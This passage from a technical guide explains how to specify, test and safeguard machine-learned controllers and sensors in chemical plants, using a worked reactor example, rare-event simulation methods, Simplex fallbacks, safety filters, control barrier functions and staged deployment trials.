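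Once the owners have set a target for the whole system, they can work backwards to the performance that the model needs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system, in which a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis:

1. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.
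2. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more.
3. If the network misses each image independently with probability q, the probability of failure is

   P = Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(12−i), for i = 7 to 12

4. This meets the target if q is no more than about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.
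5. To show that the test result is close enough to the network's true miss rate, Pai uses a standard bound, N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). With ε = 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, the test needs 26,393 independent images.

The model therefore needs a recall of only 90% per image to meet a demanding system target. The example reactor also gives 12 readings between a loss of cooling and the trip point, so the same calculation would apply to its fault detector, although six detections would take at least six minutes.

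Step 3 is the weak point because successive images show the same sign in the same light, so the network tends to miss all of them or none. If it missed every image of one sign in ten, its miss rate per image would still be 0.1, but the system would fail on 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that independence can be assumed when setting requirements, though not when verifying them, which needs tests on realistic sequences. Those tests must check the system target directly, and showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 encounters without a missed sign. On the reactor, one frozen input card could similarly spoil all 12 readings.

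### Reaching rare failures by simulation

Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their argument. If a system receives inputs rarely in service but can process test inputs quickly, testing can show very high reliability in a feasible time. With one input a month in service and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their aviation target would take 16 days. Loss of cooling on the reactor is even rarer, and a computer could run 299 simulated cases in a few minutes.

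Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made much larger tests feasible, but added that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method for judging whether each result is correct. Suppose tests on the reactor's simulator give a PFD of 10⁻⁶, but the engineers see a 2% chance that the simulator omits an effect that would make the component fail on every demand. They can then claim a PFD of only about 0.02, and more simulated runs won't lower it.

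Plain simulation also wastes most of its computing time on uneventful operation. *Process Accident Prediction Using Transition-Path Sampling* (2016) describes an accident that happens once in five years and lasts five hours. A simulator would have to cover about 500 years of operation to collect 100 such accidents. Estimating a probability p to within about 10% takes 100/p runs, or 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million.

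#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the real probability of a condition x, and g(x) is the probability used in the simulation, each failure counts with a weight of f(x)/g(x):

p ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose the reactor's controller is at risk on days when the cooling water is unusually warm and a thermometer sticks at a low reading. Each has a probability of 0.001 a day, and for now they are independent. Engineers simulate 1,000 days and give each condition a probability of 0.5. About 250 runs have both, and in 100 of those the reactor reaches 130 °C. The weight of each failure is (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so

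p ≈ 100 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ a day, or one demand in about 6,800 years

Plain simulation would need 250 million runs to produce 100 failures.

The result can be no more accurate than the probabilities used to calculate the weights. If hot weather makes input cards more likely to freeze, the two conditions might coincide on one day in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The true probability would then be 100 times higher, and nothing in the simulation would show the error.

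Importance sampling also needs a good guess about which conditions cause failures. A single failure on a day with a stuck thermometer but normal cooling water would have a weight of about 0.004 and would add 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimate, ten times the original total. If engineers sample too heavily from the combination of conditions they expect to cause failures, they may never see that failure.

#### Subset simulation and forward-flux sampling

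Subset simulation does not need such a guess. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_last)

For the reactor, F₁ might be "the temperature exceeds 119 °C", F₂ "it exceeds 122 °C", and so on up to 130 °C. Engineers run 1,000 random disturbances and keep the worst 100. They make small random changes to these, keeping only new cases that still exceed the first level, until they have 1,000 again. They then keep the worst 100 of those and repeat the process for the next level. If each of six levels has a conditional probability of 0.1, the estimated failure probability is 10⁻⁶ after about 6,000 runs. The estimate is less precise than it would be if all the runs were independent, because the new cases resemble the ones they came from.

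The method works well only if the steps lead towards the failure. A stalled reaction at 90 °C looks safe if judged by temperature, so the procedure would discard it in the first round. The amount of unreacted material would be a better measure of progress there. The later levels also depend on how the simulator behaves above 118 °C, where the reactor has no records. Suppose the engineers fitted the reaction rate at 110 °C but assumed an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol when the true value is 110 kJ/mol. Activation energy sets how fast the rate rises with temperature, so the simulated reaction would be right at 110 °C but about 14% too slow at 130 °C. A second reaction that starts only at 125 °C would be missing from the simulation.

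Forward-flux sampling applies the same idea to a process that random noise disturbs over time. The simulator runs normally and saves its state each time it crosses a first boundary on the way to the accident. It then starts many short runs from those saved states to find what share reaches the next boundary before returning to normal, and repeats this step at each later boundary. The accident rate is the rate of crossing the first boundary multiplied by all of these shares. *Understanding Rare Safety and Reliability Events Using Forward-Flux Sampling* (Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a simulated reactor that releases heat, and *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (Sudarshan and Seider, 2024) proposed a benchmark for models trained on such data.

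*Path-Sampling and Machine Learning for Rare Abnormal Events*, by Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues, simulates a polystyrene reactor. A PID controller holds the reactor in a naturally unstable state, and random changes in the feed's concentration occasionally push it into an unsafe or unproductive state. Sudarshan and colleagues used the simulations to find how likely the reactor is to end up in one of those states instead of recovering, for many combinations of readings. They then trained a model to predict this probability from the readings and used it to set alarms. The approach suits learned components because it supplies training examples of events missing from the plant's data historian.

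However, the simulator's assumptions limit what those examples can contain. The polystyrene model treats the reactor as perfectly mixed and ignores the gel effect, in which the reaction speeds up as the mixture thickens, even though this effect could contribute to a runaway. The random changes also enter only through the feed, so no simulated accident starts with a stuck valve. An alarm model trained on these runs would inherit both gaps, and testing it on more runs from the same simulator would not reveal them.

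#### Searching for the worst disturbance

Engineers can also let an optimiser look for trouble. They define a set D of permitted disturbances, such as changes in feed rate, water temperature and sensor error, and search for the one that produces the highest temperature:

find d in D that maximises T_max(d)

If the search finds a disturbance that takes the reactor past 130 °C, the engineers have a specific case to study and fix. If it finds none, the optimiser may have missed one. The search doesn't estimate the probability of failure, but a variant of it does. Engineers transform the disturbances into independent standard normal variables, then look for the smallest combination that causes a failure. If that combination is a distance β from normal conditions, the probability of failure is roughly Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A distance of 4.75 gives a probability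 of about one in a million.

The approximation can be badly wrong if several different combinations of disturbances cause failures, or if large disturbances are more common than a normal distribution implies. The estimate also depends on D. At Buncefield, a search that varied only the flow into the tank would not have found the stuck gauge. An optimiser can also exploit errors in the simulator and report a failure that could never happen in the real plant. Engineers can take the time to check each reported failure, but they have no similar way to check failures that the simulator cannot produce, because the search never reports them.

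### Prediction intervals that miss rare conditions

Some suppliers offer a range with each estimate in place of a failure rate. Conformal prediction is a popular way to calculate one, because it works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. For the reactor's soft sensor, the steps are:

1. Set aside n laboratory samples that the model has not been trained on, and calculate the size of the error on each.
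2. For 90% coverage, sort the errors and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 samples, this is the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.3 percentage points.
3. Report each new estimate as ŷ ± 0.3.

The interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, provided the new readings come from the same mix of conditions as the samples. Drift or a change of catalyst violates this assumption.

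The guarantee is an average over all conditions, and this causes trouble even when nothing has drifted. Suppose stalled reactions occupy 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the interval misses every reading during a stall but covers 90.1% of the others, the overall coverage is

0.999 × 0.901 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.900

The guarantee holds, but the interval is wrong during stalls, when it matters. In the stall from the test data, the soft sensor's error grew by 0.1 points a minute. The true value would have fallen outside the interval within about three minutes, while the operators' screen still showed ± 0.3. Requiring 99% coverage does not solve the problem, because stalls take up only 0.1% of the time and the interval is allowed to be wrong 1% of the time.

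Engineers can calculate a separate interval for each condition, using only samples from that condition. The guarantee then also applies to stalls, if the plant can detect a stall when it happens. But a 90% interval needs at least nine samples, and samples from the same stall are too alike to count separately. The reactor has had three stalls in ten years, so collecting nine would take about 30 years. Until then, engineers would have to use the heat balance to set the range for stalled reactions, or exclude those reactions from the soft sensor's operating envelope.

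## Limiting what the component can do to the plant

Testing usually cannot show that a learned controller is safe enough in rare conditions. Engineers can instead put a simpler device between the controller and the valve to block or replace harmful outputs, so that the plant relies on a few checks that people can verify. These checks are part of the basic control system, and the trip stays separate.

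### Limits on the valve's position and speed

The simplest check is a limiter, a few lines of code in the programmable logic controller (PLC) that keep the valve signal within a permitted range. Suppose the example reactor holds 110 °C with its coolant valve 60% open, and heats up by 0.25 °C a minute for every ten percentage points the valve closes below that. With the valve shut, it heats by 1.5 °C a minute at first and faster later, which roughly fits the 12 minutes between a loss of cooling and the trip. If the limiter keeps the valve at least 40% open, the component's worst output heats the reactor by about 0.5 °C a minute, and the reactor takes up to 40 minutes to reach the trip point.

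The limiter guarantees that the valve signal stays within a fixed range, but it doesn't guarantee a safe temperature. To stop the reactor heating up at all, engineers would have to set the minimum valve position at 60%. At half the feed rate, that much cooling could make the reactor too cold, and unreacted material would build up. A fixed range is safe only if every position in it is safe in every operating state, so the plant may need a different range for each product and feed rate.

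Limiting the valve's speed gives the operators and the other safeguards more time. If the valve closes at no more than five percentage points a minute, it takes 12 minutes to shut, and the reactor reaches the trip point about six minutes later than it would if the valve shut at once. The same limit on opening would be harmful, because opening the valve from 20% to 100% would take 16 minutes. For this valve, engineers should limit only the closing speed.

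### Watchdogs and the return to a fallback controller

A watchdog timer detects a controller that has stopped. The PLC restarts a countdown whenever a new valve position arrives. If none arrives within, say, two minutes, the PLC switches the valve to a fallback controller, which is the old PID loop on the example reactor.

A simple watchdog will not catch a stale output, because the output still arrives on time. To address this, the PLC can send a counter with the sensor readings and require the learned controller to return the counter's latest value. This detects a frozen network link or a stalled data feed on the server, but not a frozen input card, because the counter would keep advancing while the readings stayed the same.

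The change of controller can itself upset the plant. While the learned controller is in charge, the PID loop's integral term, which adds up past errors, may hold a value that no longer fits. To avoid a jolt, the PLC sets this term just before the hand-over:

I = u_last − K_p·e

Here u_last is the current valve position and e is the number of degrees above the set point. Suppose the reactor is at 114 °C with a set point of 110 °C, K_p is two points of valve opening per degree, and the valve is 70% open. The integral term should be 70 − 2 × 4 = 62. If it still held an earlier value of 40, the valve would jump to 48% and reduce cooling when the reactor is already too warm.

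A smooth hand-over is wrong when the valve position is the problem. If the learned controller has closed the valve to 20%, the PID loop would start from 20% and open it gradually, when the fallback should open it fully at once despite the jolt. Engineers need two kinds of hand-over: a smooth one for when the controller has merely stopped, and an immediate one for when the reactor is getting too hot.

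### Data-centre cooling in 2018

Google used these safeguards early on in its data centres. From 2016, operators there used recommendations from a neural network to save cooling energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind then let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and chose those with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. Software in the cloud checked the chosen actions against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system checked them again against its own limits.

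If the system broke a limit, it switched smoothly to a neutral state, with ordinary rules as a backup. Operators could take over at any time. They also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which ruled out some of the possible savings. The average saving still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the failover occurred.

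*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later trial with the cooling company Trane, in which the controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as temperatures. It could always meet the action limits by discarding any action that broke one. For the measurement limits, it had to predict what each action would do, so it could guarantee them only if its predictions were correct. The controller used 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the measurement limits about as often. Both controllers broke some limits that engineers had set too tightly.

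### The Simplex architecture

A watchdog checks whether the controller is running, while the Simplex architecture also checks whether the plant can still recover. Simplex has a complex controller that is not fully verified, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a process-control design that was already 20 years old. Its original purpose was to test new controllers on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

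The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the plant out of an unsafe state. If it does, the plant stays safe no matter what the learned controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. On the reactor, the learned controller might save water and hold a steady temperature, while the fallback only stops the feed and opens the coolant valve.

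The hard part is choosing when to switch. Above some temperature, even a fully open valve can't stop the reactor heating up. The switch has to come well before that, with allowance for every delay:

T_switch = T_limit − r·t_delay − s

Here r is the fastest heating rate that the learned controller could cause, t_delay is the time from crossing the switching point until the temperature stops rising, and s is the possible sensor error. Suppose the reactor heats by up to 2 °C a minute below 120 °C. The next reading can be a minute away, the thermometer lags by another minute, and the valve and jacket need a third. With a sensor error of up to 1 °C, the monitor should switch at

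120 − 2 × 3 − 1 = 113 °C

Engineers should then compare this with the process safety time. The fallback is meant to avoid a demand, so its deadline is the 12 minutes to the trip point rather than the full 20. If the learned controller shuts the valve at 110 °C, the reactor passes 113 °C after about two minutes, which leaves ten minutes for a fallback that needs three. If the monitor waited until 128 °C, the temperature would pass 130 °C before the fallback took effect.

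A fixed switching point has to allow for the worst case, so it often triggers too early. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an alternative called real-time reachability. At every step, the monitor calculates which states the plant could soon reach and switches if any are unsafe. This gives the learned controller more freedom, but engineers must also verify a model of the plant.

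The system also needs a rule for switching back from the fallback to the machine-learning component. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). If the reactor's monitor returned control as soon as the temperature dropped below 113 °C, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. A better rule might be to return control only after the reactor has been below 108 °C for half an hour and engineers know why the switch happened.

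### A fallback that is unsafe in the state it inherits

Engineers may have tuned the PID loop for years, but only in the states that it normally produces, and a learned controller can take the reactor into other states. In the stalled reaction at 90 °C, for example, unreacted material is building up. If the learned controller's server fails and the PID loop takes over with a set point of 110 °C, it closes the coolant valve to warm the reactor. The reaction then restarts and releases the stored heat, so the fallback causes the accident. A fallback that stopped the feed and kept the cooling on would be much safer in this state.

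A fallback can also lose the ability to control the process. If the cooling jacket is so fouled that the valve must be fully open, the PID loop cannot provide more cooling than the learned controller could. The same is true when a coolant pump fails.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to this problem. Engineers can verify the fallback in advance for every state in which it might take over, or they can assume nothing about it and check its plan while the plant runs. With the second approach, the reactor's monitor would simulate the learned controller's next action followed by the fallback's plan. If the simulated reactor stays safe, the monitor accepts the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous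 CPS*, prove that a design of this kind is safe even though both controllers may sometimes give unsafe commands. For a chemical plant, such a proof applies only to the extent that the simulation matches the real reactor.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter changes the action and leaves the learned controller in charge. At each step it looks for a sequence of valve positions, starting with the proposed one, that keeps the predicted plant within its limits. If it finds one, it passes the proposal unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest position that works:

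minimise (u − u_L)², so that some plan starting with u keeps every predicted state within limits

Here u_L is the learned controller's proposal and u is what the valve receives. The filter usually disturbs the plant less than a complete switch to the fallback. It relies on the prediction model and on a horizon long enough to include the harm. A filter that looks ten minutes ahead would pass an action that starts a two-hour build-up of unreacted material.

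Engineers can add a safety margin to allow for prediction errors. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies a filter to antibody production and makes the margin a tuning parameter. A larger margin reduces constraint violations but also reduces performance. The method assumes, without proof, that the filter doesn't make the control loop unstable. The filter's calculation can also be difficult on a plant with many valves, so the filter needs a default action for when it finds no answer in time.

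### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does a similar job one step at a time. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. For the reactor, h = 120 − T, so h is the number of degrees left. The filter then requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

where γ is between 0 and 1. At a reading of 110 °C, h is 10. With γ = 0.2, h may fall no lower than 8 at the next reading, so that reading may not exceed 112 °C. If the reactor heats up as fast as the rule allows, the following readings are 113.6, 114.9 and 115.9 °C. The temperature approaches 120 °C but never passes it. A smaller γ slows the approach, and γ = 1 lets the reactor go straight to the limit.

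At 110 °C the filter does nothing, because the reactor heats by only 1.5 °C a minute even with the valve closed, and the rule allows 2 °C a minute. At 115 °C the rule allows 1 °C a minute, so the valve must stay at least 20% open. At 118 °C the rule allows 0.4 °C a minute, so the valve must stay at least 44% open.

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that a plant stays safe if it starts in a safe state and meets the condition at every step. But h counts as a barrier function only if every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition. If the reactor is at 119 °C and still heats by 1 °C a minute with the valve fully open, no valve position meets it. Engineers would have to choose a different h, or let the filter cut the feed as well.

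#### When the model is wrong

Suppose the jacket has fouled for four months, so that the reactor now needs the valve 80% open to hold its temperature, but the filter's model still uses 60%. The reactor then heats by 0.5 °C a minute more than the filter predicts. If the learned controller always proposes too little cooling, h settles where the error and the required recovery cancel out:

h = −0.5/γ = −0.5/0.2 = −2.5, or 122.5 °C

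With γ = 0.05, the same error would take the reactor to 130 °C and trip it. A smaller γ slows the approach to the limit, but it also slows the recovery once the reactor has passed it.

Engineers can require an extra margin of 0.5 °C at every step to cover the error. With γ = 0.2 and an accurate model, the filter would then hold the reactor at or below 117.5 °C, so the plant would lose 2.5 °C of its operating range. It is better to compare every prediction with the next reading, which would reveal this error within a few minutes, and correct the model.

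Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the condition only on average and derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. Suppose the reactor starts at 110 °C and random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C disturb each reading. If the learned controller always goes as far as the rule allows, then by their formula the probability of passing 120 °C is at most about 7% within five minutes and 63% within ten. The true probabilities are probably lower, but the proof gives a useful guarantee only over a short time.

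#### When the sensor reads low

If the reactor's thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the filter receives 110 °C when the true temperature is 115 °C. It then allows the next reading to reach 112 °C, which corresponds to a true temperature of 117 °C. As the reading approaches the 120 °C limit, the true temperature approaches 125 °C. The filter works as designed and indicates that the limit holds, although the reactor can be almost 5 °C above it.

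Comparing predictions with readings won't reveal a constant error of this kind, because each prediction starts from the same wrong thermometer. A heat balance or a second thermometer might reveal it. The trip has its own thermometer, so it would still act at 130 °C, but the usual ten degrees between the operating limit and the trip have shrunk to five.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposes requiring the action to be safe for every true state consistent with the reading. If the thermometer could be wrong by 5 °C either way, a reading of 110 °C could mean a true temperature of 115 °C, where the permitted rise is one degree instead of two. The next reading therefore may not exceed 111 °C, and no reading may exceed 115 °C. If the thermometer is accurate, the plant loses five degrees of its operating range.

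This method needs a reliable bound on the error. Drift can take a thermometer past a 5 °C bound within a year, so the guarantee depends on regular calibration. Engineers also can't just choose a very large margin because, according to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), very large robustness settings can make the control signal fluctuate sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimated state.

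### Experiments on simulated chemical processes

In reinforcement learning (RL), a controller learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Designers usually include a safety limit by subtracting a penalty from that reward whenever the controller breaks the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits on the expected total violation from limits that hold at every moment. Process plants need limits that hold at every moment, because a controller can keep violations low on average and still cause one severe overheating.

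*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) found that penalties alone worked badly in a simulated reactor that makes polymer in batches. The limits included the temperature the reactor would reach if all its unreacted material reacted at once. Of 288 RL controllers trained to set the feed and the cooling directly, only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed per batch, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of states. The best one broke them in 1.54% of states, which would be about 22 minutes a day in continuous operation, and took longer per batch than a manual recipe.

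Brandner and Lucia then restricted the RL controller to choosing 14 numbers in the recipe, such as the speed of the feed increase and the PID settings, and left the rest to ordinary PID loops. The three best controllers, one for each choice of reward, broke no limits in 50 batches each and finished more than an hour sooner than the manual recipe on average. In this case the restriction improved both safety and performance, probably because it made the learning problem much easier. However, with no violations in 50 batches, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is still about 6% per batch, and all the batches ran on the simulator used for training.

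A filter can also be a learned component. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on records of a simulated polymer reactor and added a second neural network that adjusts each action to lower the predicted cost. The combination could outperform conventional control and was stable during start-up and two kinds of product change. The second network is easy to add to an existing controller because it needs no explicit list of limits, but without one it cannot guarantee that the plant will stay within any particular limit. Neither network learns about conditions missing from the records.

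Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a predictive check that contains no learned parts. A language model set two purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and conventional controllers followed them. Before each change, the check copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes and looked for violations of nine limits. If it found one, it kept the last target that had passed.

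Under one disturbance, the language model began to treat the column's drifting purity as its new target in six of ten runs. The check reduced the 95th percentile of the total purity error over an hour from 11.5 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for a conventional predictive controller. However, it could not undo the drift. Each early step looked safe for 30 minutes, so the check allowed it, and the stored target drifted too. When the language model later proposed returning to the correct purity, the check rejected the move as infeasible and kept the drifted target.

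The check intervened on 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 534 of those cases, it intervened because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. Of the 590 interventions, 318 replaced a wrong target with the correct one, 221 replaced the correct target with itself, and 51 ended the run because no earlier target had passed. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step, although the column had behaved well there. Rosenthal's test also favoured the check in one respect, because it used the same simulator to represent the column and to predict its behaviour. A real plant would add model error.

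### Whether the model's quality still matters

Some supporters of safety filters argue that a good enough filter makes the quality of the learned controller irrelevant to safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the plant out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. With such a filter, even a controller that chose actions at random could do no harm. The argument is attractive for a regulated plant because engineers could verify the filter once and retrain the controller as often as they liked.

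For simple limits this is nearly true. If the whole permitted range is safe, engineers don't need to know how the controller chooses within it. More elaborate filters depend on the state of the plant, some of which may be unmeasured. A barrier on the reactor's temperature has no effect on a stalled reaction at 90 °C. Engineers could use h = 120 − (T + 5x), where x is the percentage of unreacted material, but they would need a source for x. If they used the soft sensor that missed a 12-point build-up, h would be wrong by 60 °C. Safety would then depend heavily on the soft sensor's quality, even if it did not depend on the controller's.

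The controller's quality also determines how often the plant needs the filter or the fallback. Suppose the reactor's fallback fails to prevent a demand on the trip once in every 100 switches. A good controller that causes one switch a year adds 0.01 demands a year, bringing the total to 0.11, and the expected rate of runaways is 0.11 × 0.005, or one in about 1,800 years. A poor controller that causes one switch a week adds 0.52 demands a year, which raises the rate to one in about 320 years. If each switch stops the feed, even a needless one leads to a restart, when accidents are most likely, and the poor controller causes 52 extra restarts a year instead of one. Frequent needless switches may also tempt operators to turn the monitor off.

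Rosenthal's experiment supports the same view. A one-line change to the language model's instructions eliminated the drift, which had occurred in six in ten runs, whereas the check had only limited the damage.

Even so, a fallback makes the required quality much easier to demonstrate. Showing directly that a controller adds no more than 0.1 demands a year takes about 30 years without a failure. If the fallback works 99 times in 100, the controller can cause up to ten switches to the fallback a year. About 110 days without a switch would show with 95% confidence that the controller stays within that limit under the conditions that occurred in those days. Supporting the figure for the fallback would also take 299 successful test switches, but engineers can stage those in plant states they choose.

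## Moving from simulation to live operation

Even with limits and a fallback in place, engineers have good reason to hand over control gradually. They can take a learned component through an offline test, a simulator, a test with real control hardware, silent running, advisory mode and closed-loop control of one unit before putting it into routine use. The risk to the plant generally rises along the way, and after a year of work it is easy to find reasons to continue, so they should write down beforehand which results let the component advance and which stop the trial.

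### Tests without the real process

An offline test runs the component on records from the data historian. For a soft sensor or fault detector, this produces a scorecard by condition. A controller is harder to test this way. If the historian shows the example reactor's coolant valve at 60% and the learned controller proposes 45%, the records don't show what would have happened at 45%. Engineers can still review the controller's proposals in each of the 38 recorded faults, and retrain it if they can't explain them.

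A simulated reactor responds to the controller's actions, and engineers can cut off its cooling as often as they like. They first have to check that the simulator reproduces upsets from the plant's records. If the real reactor took 12 minutes to reach its trip point after losing cooling and the simulated one takes 16, a controller trained on the simulator has learned with four more minutes to respond than the real reactor allows. Engineers should also vary quantities that are hard to measure, such as jacket fouling, from run to run so that the result doesn't depend on one guess.

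The next test, called hardware in the loop, connects the simulated reactor to the PLC, network and server that will run on site. It reveals mistakes in units, timing and wiring. If the model outputs valve positions from 0 to 1 and the PLC reads them on a scale of 0 to 100, an intended opening of 60% becomes 0.6%, which nearly shuts the valve. Engineers can also unplug cables and freeze the data to check that the fallback takes over. They learn nothing new about the vessel or the jacket, which are still simulated. In 2019 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, tried its learning algorithm on a training rig with three water tanks and random disturbances to the flow (Yokogawa, 2022). The rig had real flows and delays, though it wasn't much like a reactor.

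### Silent running beside the plant

In silent running, the component receives live readings and a computer stores its outputs, but operators don't see them and no controller uses them. Problems with live data often appear then. For example, a laboratory might take a sample at 8:00 and report the result at 10:00, while the historian files it under 8:00. A soft sensor tested offline on the historian's data would have had the result two hours earlier than it would in live operation.

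Control Engineering's *Promoting Excellence in Process Automation* describes silent running with ordinary software that automated operators' procedures. None of the automated procedures was fully satisfactory when engineers first tried it in the control room. Some needed extra checks on the process, and some ran too fast or too slowly. The engineers then ran the software alongside the real operation, without letting it act, and adjusted it until it closely matched what operators did. Matching the operators is a weaker criterion for a learned controller, because it may be meant to outperform them. The cases to examine are those where the controller and the operators disagree.

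Silent running cannot show how the plant responds to the component's own actions, because something else is still moving the valve. The next temperature depends on the present one and on the valve position:

silent running: T_next = f(T, u_PID)

closed loop: T_next = f(T, u_L)

Suppose a learned controller runs silently while a PID controller operates a reactor's cooling valve. At 110 °C, the PID controller holds the valve at 60% and the learned controller proposes 57%. If the learned controller operated the valve, this steady three-point difference would heat the reactor by about 0.075 °C a minute, or 4.5 °C an hour, though it looks harmless in the log. Whether the learned controller would then open the valve depends on what it proposes at 112 or 115 °C, and the log has little data at those temperatures because the PID controller rarely lets the reactor get that warm. Silent running also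 hides oscillation, where a controller overreacts to the delayed effect of its own last move.

For a fault detector, however, silent running is probably the fairest test, because the detector's warnings change nothing until somebody acts on them. Six months of silent running on the reactor would include one start-up, six product changes and about two faults. That is long enough to measure the false-alarm rate in production, but two faults are too few to measure the detection rate.

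### Advisory mode and the advice that operators reject

In advisory mode, operators see the component's recommendations and decide whether to carry them out. This tests whether operators understand the advice and whether the process responds as expected. However, when operators reject bad advice, the results of the advice they accept overstate the component's performance.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 recommendations for the reactor are bad. Operators reject 80 of the bad ones and, out of caution, 50 of the good ones. They carry out 870, including 20 bad ones:

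bad advice among accepted recommendations: 20 / 870 = 2.3%

bad advice among all recommendations: 100 / 1,000 = 10%

In closed-loop operation, no operator rejects bad recommendations, so the share of bad settings would be more than four times what the accepted recommendations suggested. Skilled operators make the trial more misleading because they catch more of the bad recommendations. Logging every recommendation, with the reason for each rejection, and running the rejected ones through the simulator corrects for this.

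Operators also slow the component down. A controller that works well when a person enters its settings every 15 minutes may be unstable when it moves a valve directly every minute.

Evonik Oxeno's models at Marl and Antwerp run in advisory mode, with operators reviewing their recommendations. The models combine machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates, and draw on more than a million simulations run in advance. Chemical Processing reports that a column separating 1-butene used 6% less steam a day on average after operators received a dashboard in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. This seems to be a before-and-after comparison, so changes in feed or weather could account for part of the saving. Evonik is developing a way to send the results to its control systems automatically. That would need a new trial, because operators were reviewing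 the recommendations when the company measured the 6% saving.

Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a separate pilot in Singapore that uses models from Imubit, a software supplier, to advise on catalyst life and operating strategy. The companies plan to establish performance baselines and measurement methods during the pilot. It would be safer to set both beforehand, when nobody knows which baseline would make the results look better.

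### Five warnings at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies has tested an early-warning system from the automation company Honeywell at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The pilot covers a coker, a unit that breaks down heavy oil with heat, where dips in steam pressure can trip a compressor and shut the unit down. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) reports that, in preliminary results, the system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. The target was 10 to 15 minutes, and the warnings gave operators time to shed less important equipment, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025).

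In its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), a liaison council of three Japanese ministries asks more of an early-warning model. It should miss few events, warn early enough for people to act, and not warn so often that checking takes up too much of their time. To judge the Port Arthur system on these terms, a plant would need:

- The number of false warnings. If there were five, half of all the warnings were right. If there were 500, about one in 100 was.
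- The number of events that the system missed. Five out of 20 would be poor. Five out of five would be good, though still compatible with a true detection rate of only 55%.
- The hours observed. Over six months, 500 false warnings would be nearly three a day, but over five years they would be about two a week.

Neither article gives these figures. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that the steam trial began in May 2025 and ended a year later, but not how many hours the model ran. A TotalEnergies engineer told the magazine that accuracy had increased by 85%, but gave no starting value, and said that operators had acted on at least two warnings.

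Acting on a warning makes it harder to tell whether the warning was correct. If operators cut their use of steam and the pressure then holds, they may have prevented a dip or responded to a false warning. A plant can avoid this problem by assessing warnings during silent running, before anyone responds to them.

The average lead time can also be misleading. Warnings of 2, 4, 14, 18 and 22 minutes average 12, but the first two would leave operators little time.

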